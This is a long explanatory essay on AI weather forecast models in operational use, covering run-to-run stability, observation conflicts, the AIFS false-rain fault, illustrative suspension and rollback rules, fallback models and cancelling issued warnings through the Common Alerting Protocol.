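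In ECMWF's forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, error correlated more strongly with spread (0.45 to 0.67) than with jump (0.18 to 0.29). The correlation between jump and error was even weaker for the American ensemble (−0.01 to 0.19). Richardson and colleagues advise forecasters to judge confidence by the spread rather than by how steady the forecast has been.

Total movement over a sequence of runs correlated with the average error, at 0.54 to 0.67, since a forecast that starts far from the truth has to move further to reach it. Back-and-forth movement alone had correlations of −0.30, −0.01 and −0.30 for the three centres, so forecasts that wavered more were, if anything, slightly better. The jumpiest cases also differed between centres. Before Hurricane Laura hit Louisiana in 2020, ECMWF's ensemble alternated for several runs between a western and a more central landfall on the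 Gulf coast, while the other two centres' ensembles did not.

The study also shows how much movement is normal. From one run to the next, the average position moved sideways by about 80 to 90 km in five-day forecasts and about 50 km in three-day forecasts. A 60 km shift in a five-day forecast is therefore smaller than usual, and an agency that flagged shifts of that size would flag most of its forecasts.

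### The flip-flop index

The flip-flop index, which DWD used to compare AICON with ICON, comes from Australian meteorologists, who wanted a measure that doesn't penalise a steady trend. Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, explain the original and extend it to wind direction. For n successive forecasts f₁ to fₙ of the same event, the index is

[ Σ|fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁| − (highest forecast − lowest forecast) ] / (n − 2)

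ECMWF illustrates flip-flopping with successive temperature forecasts of 17, 13, 16, 12 and 18°C. The changes add up to 17 degrees and the range is 6 degrees, so the index is (17 − 6) / 3, or about 3.7 degrees. In ECMWF's example of a trend, 18, 16, 16, 15 and 14°C, the changes add up to 4 degrees and the range is also 4 degrees, so the index is 0.

For three forecasts, the index equals the width of the range of decision levels at which a user would change her mind twice. If the town's forecast goes from 4.8 metres up to 5.3 and then down to 4.95, the index is 0.35 metres. Anyone who acts at a level between 4.95 and 5.3 metres, which includes the embankment's 5.0 metres, would start preparing and then stop.

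The index doesn't use the outcome, so it can't measure accuracy. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes, a sequence can look stable by this index while it drifts steadily away from the truth. The index can also miss changes that users find disruptive. Australian forecasters complained that heatwave forecasts were flip-flopping and that the service often had to cancel warnings at the peak of the heat. In *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), the index did not confirm the complaint. The problem was downgrades, and the index is 0 for a forecast that only moves down.

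AICON scored lower than ICON for wind speed, humidity, pressure and rain, both in the tropics and further north. Göcke and colleagues describe their index as counting movement away from the analysis. By that description, it would penalise a steady drift away from the truth, unlike the Australian formula.

Surface pressure forecasts show most clearly that steadiness from run to run does not imply accuracy. AICON's pressure forecasts were steadier than ICON's in April 2026, but in the preceding summer and winter its pressure errors had been larger than ICON's beyond about the second day. AICON may be steadier partly because its fields are smoother, with fewer small features that can shift between runs.

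### Four forecasts of Typhoon Sinlaku

Typhoon Sinlaku is a hard case for a spread rule. AICON's track was better than ICON's in the forecasts of 9 and 10 April 2026, but on 12 April it ran partly outside the range of ICON's ensemble.

AICON produces a single forecast, so it has no spread that could have raised a flag on any of the four days. DWD could instead have doubted AICON whenever the spread of ICON's ensemble was wide. Göcke and colleagues show the ensemble's tracks on maps but give no spread values, so it isn't possible to say which days this rule would have flagged. If it had flagged 9 or 10 April and DWD had switched to ICON's single forecast, DWD would have replaced the better track with the worse one. A wide spread in ICON's ensemble means that ICON's own forecast is uncertain, so it is a poor reason to switch to that forecast.

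A different rule would compare the disagreement between models with the ensemble spread, flagging AICON when its track leaves the range of ICON's ensemble. Göcke and colleagues report such a departure only for 12 April. By their account, the rule would have raised no flag on the two days when AICON was better, or on the 11th, when its advantage had already gone, but would have flagged it on the 12th. That is a respectable result, but it is easy to find a rule that fits one storm afterwards.

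A forecast outside the ensemble's range isn't necessarily wrong. When the M members of a reliable ensemble are sorted by value, the true value is equally likely to fall in any of the M + 1 intervals below, between and above them. Two of those intervals are outside the range, so with 40 members the true value falls outside about 5 percent of the time at any one lead time, and more often if the ensemble is overconfident. On the evening of 12 April, a forecaster could have concluded that one of the models had a problem, but she would have needed measurements of the storm to tell which.

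Neither rule deals with the storm's strength. Japan's typhoon centre estimated a lowest central pressure of 905 hPa and sustained winds of 215 km/h, and both models made the storm too weak. In the forecast of 9 April, AICON's storm stayed close to the real track for five days while ICON's drifted away from it, but ICON's storm strengthened much more. Replacing AICON with ICON that day would have improved the wind forecast and worsened the track forecast. Under a rule that treated position and strength separately, forecasters could have kept AICON's track and taken the wind forecast from another source.

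## Conflicts between forecast and observations

When AICON's track for Typhoon Sinlaku fell outside the range of ICON's ensemble, forecasters needed measurements to tell which model was wrong. Measurements also contain errors, so a reading that differs from a forecast doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is wrong. An observation conflict is a difference between a forecast and a measurement that is too large for their known errors to explain.

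### The standardised gap

To test for a conflict, a forecaster divides the gap by its typical size. For an observation y and a forecast f, whose errors have standard deviations σₒ and σ_f, the standardised gap is

z = (y − f) / √(σ_f² + σₒ²)

Suppose the forecast for the river town at 04:00 on Tuesday is 3.0 metres, with an error of 0.3 metres, and the gauge reads 4.0 metres, with an error of 0.1 metres. The combined error is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.316 metres. Dividing the 1.0-metre gap by this error gives a z of about 3.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, z falls beyond 3 in either direction by chance about once in 370 comparisons.

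Adding the two variances is correct only if the errors are independent. They may not be if the river model started from an earlier reading of the same gauge, because a gauge that reads too high then raises the forecast as well, which narrows the gap between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the typical gap shrinks to 0.26 metres and z rises to 3.8, so simply adding the variances understates the conflict.

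Repeated readings from one instrument also share errors, so four readings of 4.0 metres within an hour give the town's forecaster little more information than one. *Variational assimilation of time sequences of surface observations with serially correlated errors* (Järvinen, Andersson and Bouttier, 1999) describes a check at ECMWF that keeps or rejects a station's whole series of pressure readings together.

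A cut-off of 3 suits a forecaster who is already watching one river, but it is too low for a national network. With 5,000 gauges and nothing wrong, about 13 or 14 gaps would still exceed 3 at every check, or more than 300 a day with hourly checks. A cut-off of 4.4 would reduce the chance of any false alarm per check to about 5 percent, but it would miss the river town. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical correction, lowers the cut-off when many gauges depart from the forecast at once. A gauge that stood out alone would still need a gap of 4.4 to be flagged, but if ten stood out together, 3.9 would be enough.

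### When software rejects the measurement

Weather centres use a formula to discard bad observations before they compute an analysis. ESA's *Intro to quality control and bias correction of observations* says to reject a reading if the squared difference between it and the forecast, divided by the sum of their error variances, exceeds a chosen limit.

JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*, the manual for an American research partnership's data-checking software, describes a refinement that starts with the chance that a reading is grossly wrong. Suppose that chance is 1 percent for the town's gauge, and that a broken gauge is equally likely to show any level from 0 to 10 metres. A gap of 1.0 metre between forecast and reading then raises the chance that the gauge is broken to about 11 percent. The default limit is 10 percent, so the software would reject the reading. A gap of 1.5 metres would raise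 the chance to 98 percent.

This calculation allows for a broken gauge but not a failed forecast, so the worse the forecast is, the more certain it seems that the gauge is broken. ECMWF's *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* acknowledges this problem for surface pressure. The usual limit on the difference between observation and forecast was about 4 hPa, or six standard deviations, but the short-range forecast can be wrong by more than that near the centre of an extreme cyclone.

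According to *Quality control* (2014), a set of training slides, one station measured a pressure of 963.5 hPa during a storm that hit France on 27 December 1999. Nearby stations supported the reading, but a later ECMWF reanalysis gave 977 hPa there, an error of 13.5 hPa. In September 2009 ECMWF introduced a method that makes more use of readings that differ greatly from the forecast. When ECMWF tested it on the French storm, the method rejected outright only readings more than 20 standard deviations from the forecast.

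A forecaster who finds a conflict between a forecast and an observation should check whether the latest analysis used the observation. If the software rejected it, the next AI run will start without it and may repeat the error, which the forecaster could mistake for confirmation.

### Finding the cause in the time left

At 04:00 on Tuesday, the town's gauge is a metre above the forecast. The flood should peak at 06:00 on Wednesday and evacuating the care home takes 20 hours, so the mayor has until 10:00 on Tuesday to decide whether to evacuate it. The forecaster can work through five possible causes of the difference, starting with the quickest to check. The times in the table are invented.

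| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | The record jumps suddenly, or a camera or a person at the river shows a different level | 10 minutes |
| Local effect the model can't resolve | Gauges upstream and downstream match the forecast | 10 minutes |
| Timing error | Readings fit the forecast curve once she shifts it by some hours | 2 hours |
| Wrong starting state | Measurements already contradicted the analysis, and a run from another analysis removes the gap | 1 hour |
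| Model failure | The gap remains with a different analysis and recurs in similar floods | Weeks |

Some sensor faults cause steady errors. ESA shows that recording the wrong elevation for a weather station shifts all its pressure readings. A forecaster can spot such a fault from months of past gaps between forecasts and the station's readings, and correct for it without sending anyone to the station.

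High water is just as dangerous when its cause is local. If fallen trees have dammed the river at the town bridge, the model may be right about the rest of the valley even as the quay floods. The forecaster should then issue a warning based on the gauge reading and leave the wider forecast unchanged.

The timing check is the most difficult because a single high reading could mean either an early flood or a bigger one. Suppose the forecast curve reaches 4.0 metres at 09:00. If the flood is running five hours early, it will peak at 01:00 on Wednesday, and the mayor's deadline moves from 10:00 to 05:00. She doesn't have time to wait for two more hours of readings. An upstream gauge could resolve the question in minutes if the water there has already begun to fall. Without one, the mayor should start emptying the care home as soon as the forecaster has ruled out a faulty sensor, while the diagnosis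 continues.

To find out whether a forecast error comes from the starting state or the model, scientists run the model from another centre's analysis. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports a WMO-supported comparison in which weather services ran forecasts from 122 dates in 2024, using both their own analyses and ECMWF's. All the physics-based models forecast better from ECMWF's analysis. The Canadian and NOAA AI models also had smaller errors three to seven days ahead, which suggests that part of their usual error comes from the starting state. But developers had trained both on ECMWF data, so they may work better with input that resembles their training data.

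When a forecast conflicts with observations, it may be impossible to tell, even afterwards, whether the error came from the starting state or the model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's forecasts for 36 dates in 2017 to fit the weather that followed. Changing only the starting state cut the forecast error over ten days by 79 percent, and changing only the model cut it by almost as much, 76 percent.

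The researchers then tested each change to the starting state on Pangu-Weather, another AI model, and accepted it only if it improved both models' forecasts. Without this check, the altered starting states cut GraphCast's error by 79 percent but Pangu-Weather's by only 14 percent. With it, the figures were 31 and 21 percent. Much of GraphCast's original improvement apparently came from compensating for its own faults rather than from a better starting state. A forecaster on a night shift can't run such an experiment and doesn't need to. She can correct that night's forecast from the gauge and leave the last two causes to the model's developers.

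### Starting errors that models share

AICON starts from ICON's analysis, so an error there enters both forecasts. Write each forecast as the true level t plus a shared starting error s plus the model's own error m:

f₁ = t + s + m₁ and f₂ = t + s + m₂, so f₁ − f₂ = m₁ − m₂

An error shared by two models cancels out when their forecasts are compared with each other. If the shared error is −0.8 metres and the models' own errors are +0.1 and −0.1 metres, the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9 metres too low but differ by only 0.2 metres. Detecting the shared error requires comparing at least one of the forecasts with the gauge.

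This dependence extends well beyond Germany. *HealDA* (2026) notes that leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, all need a high-quality analysis to start from and so still rely heavily on traditional data assimilation. Of the six AI models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, all except AICON learned from the same dataset, ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis of past weather, and four of those five had further training on ECMWF's operational analyses.

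Switching to another analysis can also make the forecast worse. An AI model trained only on ERA5 receives slightly different input when it starts from an operational analysis, and according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the mismatch may grow as the model feeds its own output back in. A worse forecast after the switch therefore doesn't prove that the new analysis was less accurate.

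### AI models and record-breaking weather

The gauge may also be above the forecast because the model's training data contain no such flood. The best evidence on unprecedented weather concerns heat, cold and wind. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2020 in which the weather at a grid point was more extreme than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

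Across all weather conditions, GraphCast and Fuxi mostly predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For record-breaking events, HRES did better than GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so consulting a second one would often not have helped.

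Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that such comparisons are unfair. An AI model trained on squared error predicts an average of the possible outcomes, like the 20 mm of rain in the earlier thunderstorm example, whereas HRES predicts one possible outcome in full. They instead compared ensembles on heat in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 and the other AI ensemble they tested also scored better than the physics-based one for heat extremes at every threshold and lead time. The AI ensembles did significantly better than a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble in 279 of 280 comparisons,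 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing.

That result depends partly on which dataset defines a record. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for the year and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when scored against ERA5, but were ahead again when scored against 5,778 weather stations. Even so, 50 to 52 percent of the station records exceeded the forecasts of every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

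*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also supports the objection. It scores single forecasts by their potential accuracy, which is roughly how good they could be after ideal statistical correction. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, record type and lead time. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cautions that scoring AI models against their training data unfairly favours them.

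These findings are compatible. GraphCast's output may contain good information about a coming record even when the forecast value is too low. A duty forecaster who sees only that value has the problem that Zhang and colleagues measured, even if the comparison was unfair to the model. An AI ensemble would be more useful to her, at least for heat. Neither study tested rain or rivers, so the evidence for floods is weaker than the number of records suggests.

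A known tendency to forecast too low also changes the standardised gap (z), which assumes that errors average zero. If the town's model has been 0.6 metres too low in past large floods, only 0.4 metres of Tuesday's gap is unexpected, and z falls from 3.2 to 1.3. The forecast is still a metre too low, but the forecaster can add the known 0.6 metres to the predicted peak without waiting for a diagnosis.

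### Faults that need no measurement to spot

Forecasters can discount some errors before any observation arrives, such as AICON's false coastal rain, because it occurs at the same points and only in forecasts more than about 72 hours ahead. Göcke and colleagues found that both the number of affected points and the amount of false rain increase with lead time after that. The developers of ECMWF's AIFS removed a similar instability from an early version by giving soil moisture less weight in training. DWD is still looking for a remedy for AICON.

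Suppose AICON predicts 80 mm of rain at one point on the Italian coast on day six and almost none at the points around it. The forecaster can check whether yesterday's run predicted rain at the same point on a different day. If it did, she can ignore the 80 mm. She should be slower to dismiss rain that covers a wider area or moves with a front, because Mediterranean coasts get dangerous downpours and a forecaster who expects false rain there could overlook a real one.

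*WeatherNext 3* describes another visible fault, hexagonal patterns that follow the model's computational mesh. They are worst in the rain forecasts and in the output for individual weather stations. Statistics across the ensemble, such as the rainfall that one ensemble member in ten exceeds, are largely free of them outside Antarctica. A forecaster can therefore use those statistics while distrusting the fine detail of any single member.

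### Before the hazard has begun

On the Friday before the flood, the models predict heavy rain for Tuesday and a flood peak on Wednesday, five days away. The gauge reads 2.8 metres, exactly as forecast for that hour, so z is 0. Neither the matching reading nor the calm river is a reason to become more or less confident in the flood forecast.

Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 30 percent. Five days before a flood, the gauge agrees with the forecast for that day 98 percent of the time. When no flood follows, it agrees 99 percent of the time (both figures are invented). After seeing the two agree, she should revise the chance to

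0.30 × 0.98 / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.298

The reading changed her estimate by a fifth of a percentage point, because the river is quiet almost as often before a flood as at any other time.

The forecast that best fits early observations may not be the most accurate later. In earlier research that Vonich and Hakim review, scientists searched for small changes to the starting state that would most reduce the forecast error after 48 hours. Those changes often increased the error in the first 12 hours. A forecaster who chose between the original and adjusted forecasts by their fit to the first 12 hours of observations would therefore often have picked the one with the larger error at 48 hours.

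Rerunning an AI model from slightly different starting states may not show whether its forecast is wrong. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow quickly, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that the AI models it tested lack this rapid growth, and traced the cause to training data without the smallest and fastest motions. The lack of rapid error growth may help the models' accuracy, but it also means a day-five forecast can barely change between runs and still be wrong.

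On Friday, the useful measurements are far from the town. A weather system that moves at 10 metres per second covers about 4,300 km in five days, so the rain that will fall on the hills may depend on winds and moisture over an ocean. Satellites and aircraft can show whether the analysis has those winds and that moisture right. But sometimes the hazard doesn't exist yet. A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, DeepMind's model indicated that it could, according to The Straits Times. Forecasters could then check the surrounding winds and the sea temperature, but they had no storm to measure.

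## Rollback and the withdrawal of warnings

A forecaster can correct a single wrong forecast. If the AI model disagrees with the measurements run after run, the agency has to decide whether to keep using the model and what to do about warnings already sent based on its forecasts. The table shows one workable way to divide these decisions within the river town's flood service. It is an illustration, not an agency's published procedure.

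| Step | Who orders it | Time needed | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one run | Duty forecaster | Minutes | The next run enters the forecast as usual |
| Suspend the model | Shift supervisor | One forecast cycle | The model keeps running in the background |
| Restore an earlier version | Head of operations, with the developers | Hours if the old version is ready to run | Any fault in the data the model starts from |
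| Withdraw a warning | Officer authorised to issue warnings | Minutes with a prepared text | Evacuations already under way |

A suspended model should keep running so that the service can tell whether it has recovered. The service also has to remove the model's output from every average and river model that uses it.

### Urgent fixes at ECMWF and in the United States

None of the ECMWF, DWD and NOAA documents discussed here gives a numerical threshold for taking an AI model out of use, though the agencies may keep such thresholds in internal manuals. They have published accounts of faults and repairs. The most detailed concerns false rain in AIFS Single, ECMWF's AI model for single (non-ensemble) forecasts.

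Version 1.0 performed well in early 2025 but then began to forecast rain day after day at the same grid points, even under clear skies. One of these points was in the English Fens and another was in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. Pinnington, who calls the fault "Rain Pox" in presentation slides, attributes it to a false link AIFS had learned between soil moisture and rain, combined with an upgrade of the physics-based system that had changed the soil moisture in the analysis.

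On 14 May, ECMWF made an emergency correction to soil moisture in its physics-based forecasts, and it later apologised for not telling users sooner. This was probably the correction to the starting conditions that Pinnington lists among the remedies. ECMWF also retrained AIFS, giving soil moisture a hundredth of its former weight. ECMWF introduced the result, version 1.1, on 31 July, 11 weeks after the emergency correction. (A paper on the new version, *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), dates the release to 27 August.)

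None of these accounts mentions a return to the previous version, 0.2.1. ECMWF first added soil moisture in version 1.0, so the older version would probably not have had the fault. But users would have lost the other additions, such as cloud cover, snowfall and wind at 100 metres, and the fault usually added just a millimetre or two of rain at scattered points. For a centre with many kinds of users, it was reasonable to keep the faulty version and publish a description of the fault.

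A flood service might have decided differently. AIFS has a resolution of about 28 km, so 25 mm of false rain over one grid cell adds almost 20 million cubic metres of water to the forecast. If all of it ran off within a day, it would raise a river's predicted flow by about 230 cubic metres per second. Switching to the physics-based model would have avoided the link AIFS had learned, but that model also had the soil moisture problem.

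ECMWF restored an earlier data format, though not an earlier model, in May 2026. When version 2 of AIFS went live on 12 May, its public files listed the grid from longitude 0° instead of 180°. A program written for the old order would have taken each town's weather from the opposite side of the globe. A user reported the change in ECMWF's forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (2026). ECMWF replied that it was an unintended side effect and restored the old order from the 06:00 UTC run on 13 May. Another user found that some averages from the AI ensemble were missing beyond day 10, and ECMWF regenerated them for all previous runs.

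US National Weather Service notices can arrive after a model change has taken effect. On 15 June 2026 the service fixed a bug in its physics-based ensemble, starting with the 12:00 UTC run. The notice, Michaud's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026), went out at 15:55. The July upgrade of the main American AI model also began with a 12:00 UTC run, and the service sent the notice at 19:20 UTC that day. The July notice lists no fallback in case the new version fails. A river service that had received no earlier notice could have seen its forecast levels jump before it learned that the model had changed.

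The National Weather Service's *Changes to NCEP Models and Implementation Dates to NOAAPORT* lists no return to an earlier model version between 2017 and 2026, though it may leave out short emergency reversals. It does show that the agency paused a new version of its main physics-based model in February 2019 and introduced it that June. A pause before launch is easier than a rollback because nobody depends on the new version yet.

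Operators can deal with a failed run much faster than developers can repair a model. On 6 May 2026, a supercomputer fault disrupted several American models at about 21:15 UTC. By 21:42, the senior duty meteorologist had announced that staff had rerun the affected jobs and that users should expect minor delays (Kempisty, 2026, *PRODUCTION MODEL DELAYS*).

### An illustrative rule for suspending a model

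The river town's flood service could combine the two warning signs from the previous sections, ensemble spread and observation conflict. All limits here are invented. The service suspends the AI model if, in the same cycle, the spread of its peak forecast exceeds 50 cm and z, the standardised gap between forecast and gauge in either direction, exceeds 3. It also suspends the model if z exceeds 3 in two cycles in a row. The forecaster then uses the physics-based model, chosen in advance as the fallback. The AI model returns after four cycles in a row with a spread below 40 cm and z below 2.

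A wide spread alone is a poor reason to suspend a model, because the weather may simply be hard to predict. A single conflict may come from a faulty gauge or a flood that is running early. If successive cycles were independent, a model that is working properly would exceed 3 twice in a row about once in 137,000 pairs of cycles. But a gauge that is stuck too high would produce both conflicts, so the supervisor should have someone check the gauge before suspending the model.

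The service should calculate z from the model's typical past error rather than the current spread, because a wide spread would hide the conflict. With the errors assumed earlier for the town, a gap of 0.95 metres gives a z of 3. If the service used a current spread of 0.6 metres instead, the gap would have to reach 1.8 metres to give the same z.

One spread limit may not suit every hazard, either. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* notes that the spread of its AI ensemble is, on average, larger than the error of the ensemble mean. The comparison described earlier found the opposite for the strength of tropical cyclones. The spread could therefore exceed a single limit too often in ordinary weather and too rarely in tropical cyclones.

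In the invented sequence below, the AI model points to a peak of about 5.4 metres throughout and the fallback to about 4.7.

| Cycle | Spread (cm) | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 00:00 | 35 | 0.8 | AI model in use |
| Day 1, 06:00 | 58 | 1.9 | In use: only the spread is too wide |
| Day 1, 12:00 | 44 | 3.2 | In use: first conflict |
| Day 1, 18:00 | 46 | 3.6 | Suspended: second conflict in a row |
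| Day 2, 00:00 | 42 | 2.7 | Fallback; cycle not clean |
| Day 2, 06:00 | 47 | 3.4 | Fallback; cycle not clean |
| Day 2, 12:00 | 45 | 3.1 | Fallback; cycle not clean |
| Day 2, 18:00 | 36 | 1.4 | Fallback; first clean cycle |
| Day 3, 00:00 | 33 | 1.1 | Fallback; second |
| Day 3, 06:00 | 31 | 0.7 | Fallback; third |
| Day 3, 12:00 | 30 | 0.9 | Fourth clean cycle: AI model returns |

The rule suspends the model six hours after the first conflict. The forecaster doesn't have to wait that long, because she can ignore the 12:00 run on her own authority.

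### Why restoring a model takes stronger evidence

If the service had restored the model after any single cycle that fell below the limits for suspension, the AI model in the example would have returned at 00:00 on day 2 and been suspended again at 12:00. The forecaster's starting point would have gone from 4.7 metres to 5.4 and back within 12 hours, crossing the top of the 5.0-metre embankment each time. The mayor would have had to decide about the care home while the forecast changed for reasons unrelated to the river.

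A faulty model can also look healthy for a single cycle. If a fault shifts z to an average of 3, with the usual scatter of 1 around it, half of all cycles will fall below 3 but only 16 percent below 2. The chance that four independent cycles all fall below 2 is about 1 in 1,600. A healthy model would pass the same test 83 percent of the time. A strict limit therefore keeps out nearly all faulty models, though it delays the return of some healthy ones.

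Those figures are too optimistic, because cycles six hours apart share much of the same weather. Four clean cycles on a dry day may be little better evidence than one. Some faults are also intermittent. ECMWF observed that the false rain in AIFS did not appear in every run, even at the affected points, so a few clean runs would not have proved that it had gone. For an intermittent fault, the developers have to find the cause, correct it and rerun the model on past floods before the service restores it.

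The National Weather Service uses a longer test of this sort before it changes its National Blend of Models, a statistical combination of forecasts. One update had to run for 30 days without a technical failure. When it failed, developers corrected a coding error and the agency restarted the test on 10 January 2020, according to the agency's *Correction to Properly Pack Low Level Wind Shear Data* (2020). The agency then planned to introduce the update around 18 February. The test checks whether the software runs reliably, so a model could pass it and still forecast badly.

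The weather can also delay a change. For a later version of the blend, the National Weather Service (2024) said it would postpone the launch to the next quiet weekday if significant weather was occurring or expected. A flood service could apply the same rule to restoring a suspended model. This would avoid a sudden jump in the forecast during a flood, but the forecaster might have to work with the weaker model until the water fell. She could still use the AI forecast as additional guidance.

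### Fallbacks that make the forecast worse

Suspending a model helps only if the fallback is better at that moment. Suppose the AI model's typical error is 40 cm when it is healthy and 90 cm when it is faulty, while the fallback's is always 55 cm. A justified suspension reduces the error by 35 cm, and an unnecessary one increases it by 15 cm. If p is the share of suspensions in which the AI model really is faulty, the rule reduces the average error when

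p × 35 > (1 − p) × 15

which means p has to be above 30 percent. With a fallback whose typical error is 80 cm, the gain shrinks to 10 cm and the harm grows to 40 cm, so p has to be above 80 percent. The same limits could then do more harm than good, even though nothing about the AI model has changed.

The better fallback may also depend on the variable. If DWD replaced all of AICON's output because AICON is weak at forecasting surface pressure, the temperature forecast could get worse.

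Since June 2026 the National Weather Service has published accuracy statistics for its AI models on two new web pages, announced in *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (Levit, 2026). The statistics can help a service choose a fallback model, but an average over all days doesn't show which model is better on the days when the rule would suspend one. The service needs to score both models on just those days.

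A physics-based fallback also costs money when nobody is using it. NOAA's AI ensemble has skill comparable to the agency's physics-based ensemble and needs 9 percent of the computing resources, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. If NOAA runs both, the physics-based ensemble accounts for about 92 percent of their combined computing. A finance ministry could easily see cutting such a fallback as a way to save money.

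The saving would be smaller than it looks, because the AI models still need the conventional system's analysis. The agency would have to keep its data assimilation, including the short physics-based forecasts it uses, and could drop only the longer forecasts. Models that work directly from observations would not need the analysis, but they still perform significantly worse than operational physics-based systems, according to *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026). The paper presents a competitive model that learns only from observations, but its forecasts are regional rather than global.

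Because both kinds of model start from the same analysis, the service needs a second fallback for when that analysis is wrong. It could use a model that starts from another centre's analysis, or forecast the next few hours from gauge readings.

An agency can also retire a model that another organization has named as its fallback. Michaud's *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) set 6 October 2026 as the end date for several older American regional forecast systems. Their replacement was due the same day, with test data available from 11 August, according to Michaud's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026). A river service whose manual named one of the old systems had eight weeks to compare it with the replacement and reset its limits.

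Staff also need to stay practised with the fallback. A forecaster who has worked from the AI model for three years may have forgotten that the physics-based fallback predicts rain in the hills too early. The flood service could have one shift a month prepare its forecast from the fallback alone and compare it with the published forecast.

### AICON's containers and the limits of reconstruction

An agency can restore an earlier version quickly only if it has kept everything that version needs to run. DWD packages AICON in a container, which holds the model and all the software it depends on. The same container runs in development, testing and operations, and DWD records the contents of each container in version control. Operators can start an older container without rebuilding its software. Containers were new to DWD's forecast production, and the agency is considering them for its physics-based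 models too.

Göcke and colleagues describe several further safeguards. Developers rewrote the code that runs the forecasts to leave out features AICON doesn't use, and a second person checked most changes. DWD provided redundant hardware, spare computing capacity to absorb delays, and backup systems. Operators control the whole chain around the clock and have written troubleshooting procedures. But Göcke and colleagues do not say when operators should switch to a backup or return to an earlier version, or who would authorise either step.

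A container preserves the software but not the input data. If DWD changed ICON's analysis and then brought back an AICON version from before the change, the old model would receive input unlike anything in its training. ECMWF's false rain came from a similar mismatch. DWD should therefore test an old version with current input before relying on it as a fallback.

AICON's forecasts are also not reproducible bit for bit, whereas those of physics-based models normally are. If DWD runs the same container twice on the same input, some digits of the forecast may differ. One reason is that parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. In arithmetic that rounds every result to three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice, one step at a time, gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. Göcke and colleagues report that preventing such differences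 would have required much more computing, which DWD judged not worth the benefit.

Such small differences probably matter little to the weather forecast, but they matter more to an investigator who wants to know why a rule suspended the model on a particular night. If z was 3.01 that night and a rerun gives 2.99, it will look as if the rule should not have acted. The service should therefore archive the output its forecasters saw, along with the input and the version number, instead of relying on a rerun.

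### Ending a warning already sent

Suspending the model behind a warning is a reason to review the warning, but not necessarily to withdraw it. Suppose the AI model put the chance of a flood at one in three, and the fallback puts it at 12 percent. In the river town, acting is worthwhile above 5 percent, so the warning should stand. Part of the preparation is also complete by then, which lowers the threshold for continuing, as with the stop rules for funded actions.

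If the service decides to end the warning, it has to send a message to the software that distributes the warning. Many warning systems exchange messages in the Common Alerting Protocol, a general format for all hazards and networks. The standards body OASIS approved the current version, *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2*, in July 2010. Each message has a type. An "Alert" is the first message about a hazard. An "Update" replaces an earlier message, and a "Cancel" retracts one as a false alarm, according to OASIS. Both have to identify the earlier message.

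An Update is usually the right choice when the forecast has changed. If the storm passes north of the hills, the town's warning was reasonable when the service sent it and has now ended. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for agencies that supply alerts to the company, first recommends giving every alert an expiry time so that it ends on its own. The second choice is an Update with the response type "All Clear" that expires soon afterwards, and the third is a Cancel.

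Cancel suits a warning that should never have gone out, such as a test message sent to the public. According to a discussion on an OASIS mailing list, earlier versions of the format had no "All Clear", so agencies also used Cancel to end warnings about real hazards. A Cancel in an archive therefore doesn't prove that the warning was false.

Paulsen explains in *Clarify and standardize ways to cancel a CAP alert* that a Cancel ends the whole alert, whereas an Update can end one information block within it. If the town's alert had separate blocks for the quay and the care home, the service could end the care home's warning and keep the quay's.

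People who received the original warning may never hear of a Cancel. Ham (2019), a contractor who worked as a systems architect on the US federal alerting system, wrote that a Cancel creates no new broadcast on the Emergency Alert System, which carries warnings on radio and television. He added that the federal system rejects a Cancel for a message that has already expired. If a warning expires at 18:00 and the service discovers at 18:10 that it was wrong, the service has to send a new message. It would need one anyway to reach people who are still on their way to a shelter.

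### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during an internal drill, Hawaii's emergency agency told people across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No AI was involved in the false alert, which the agency took 38 minutes to correct through the same system.

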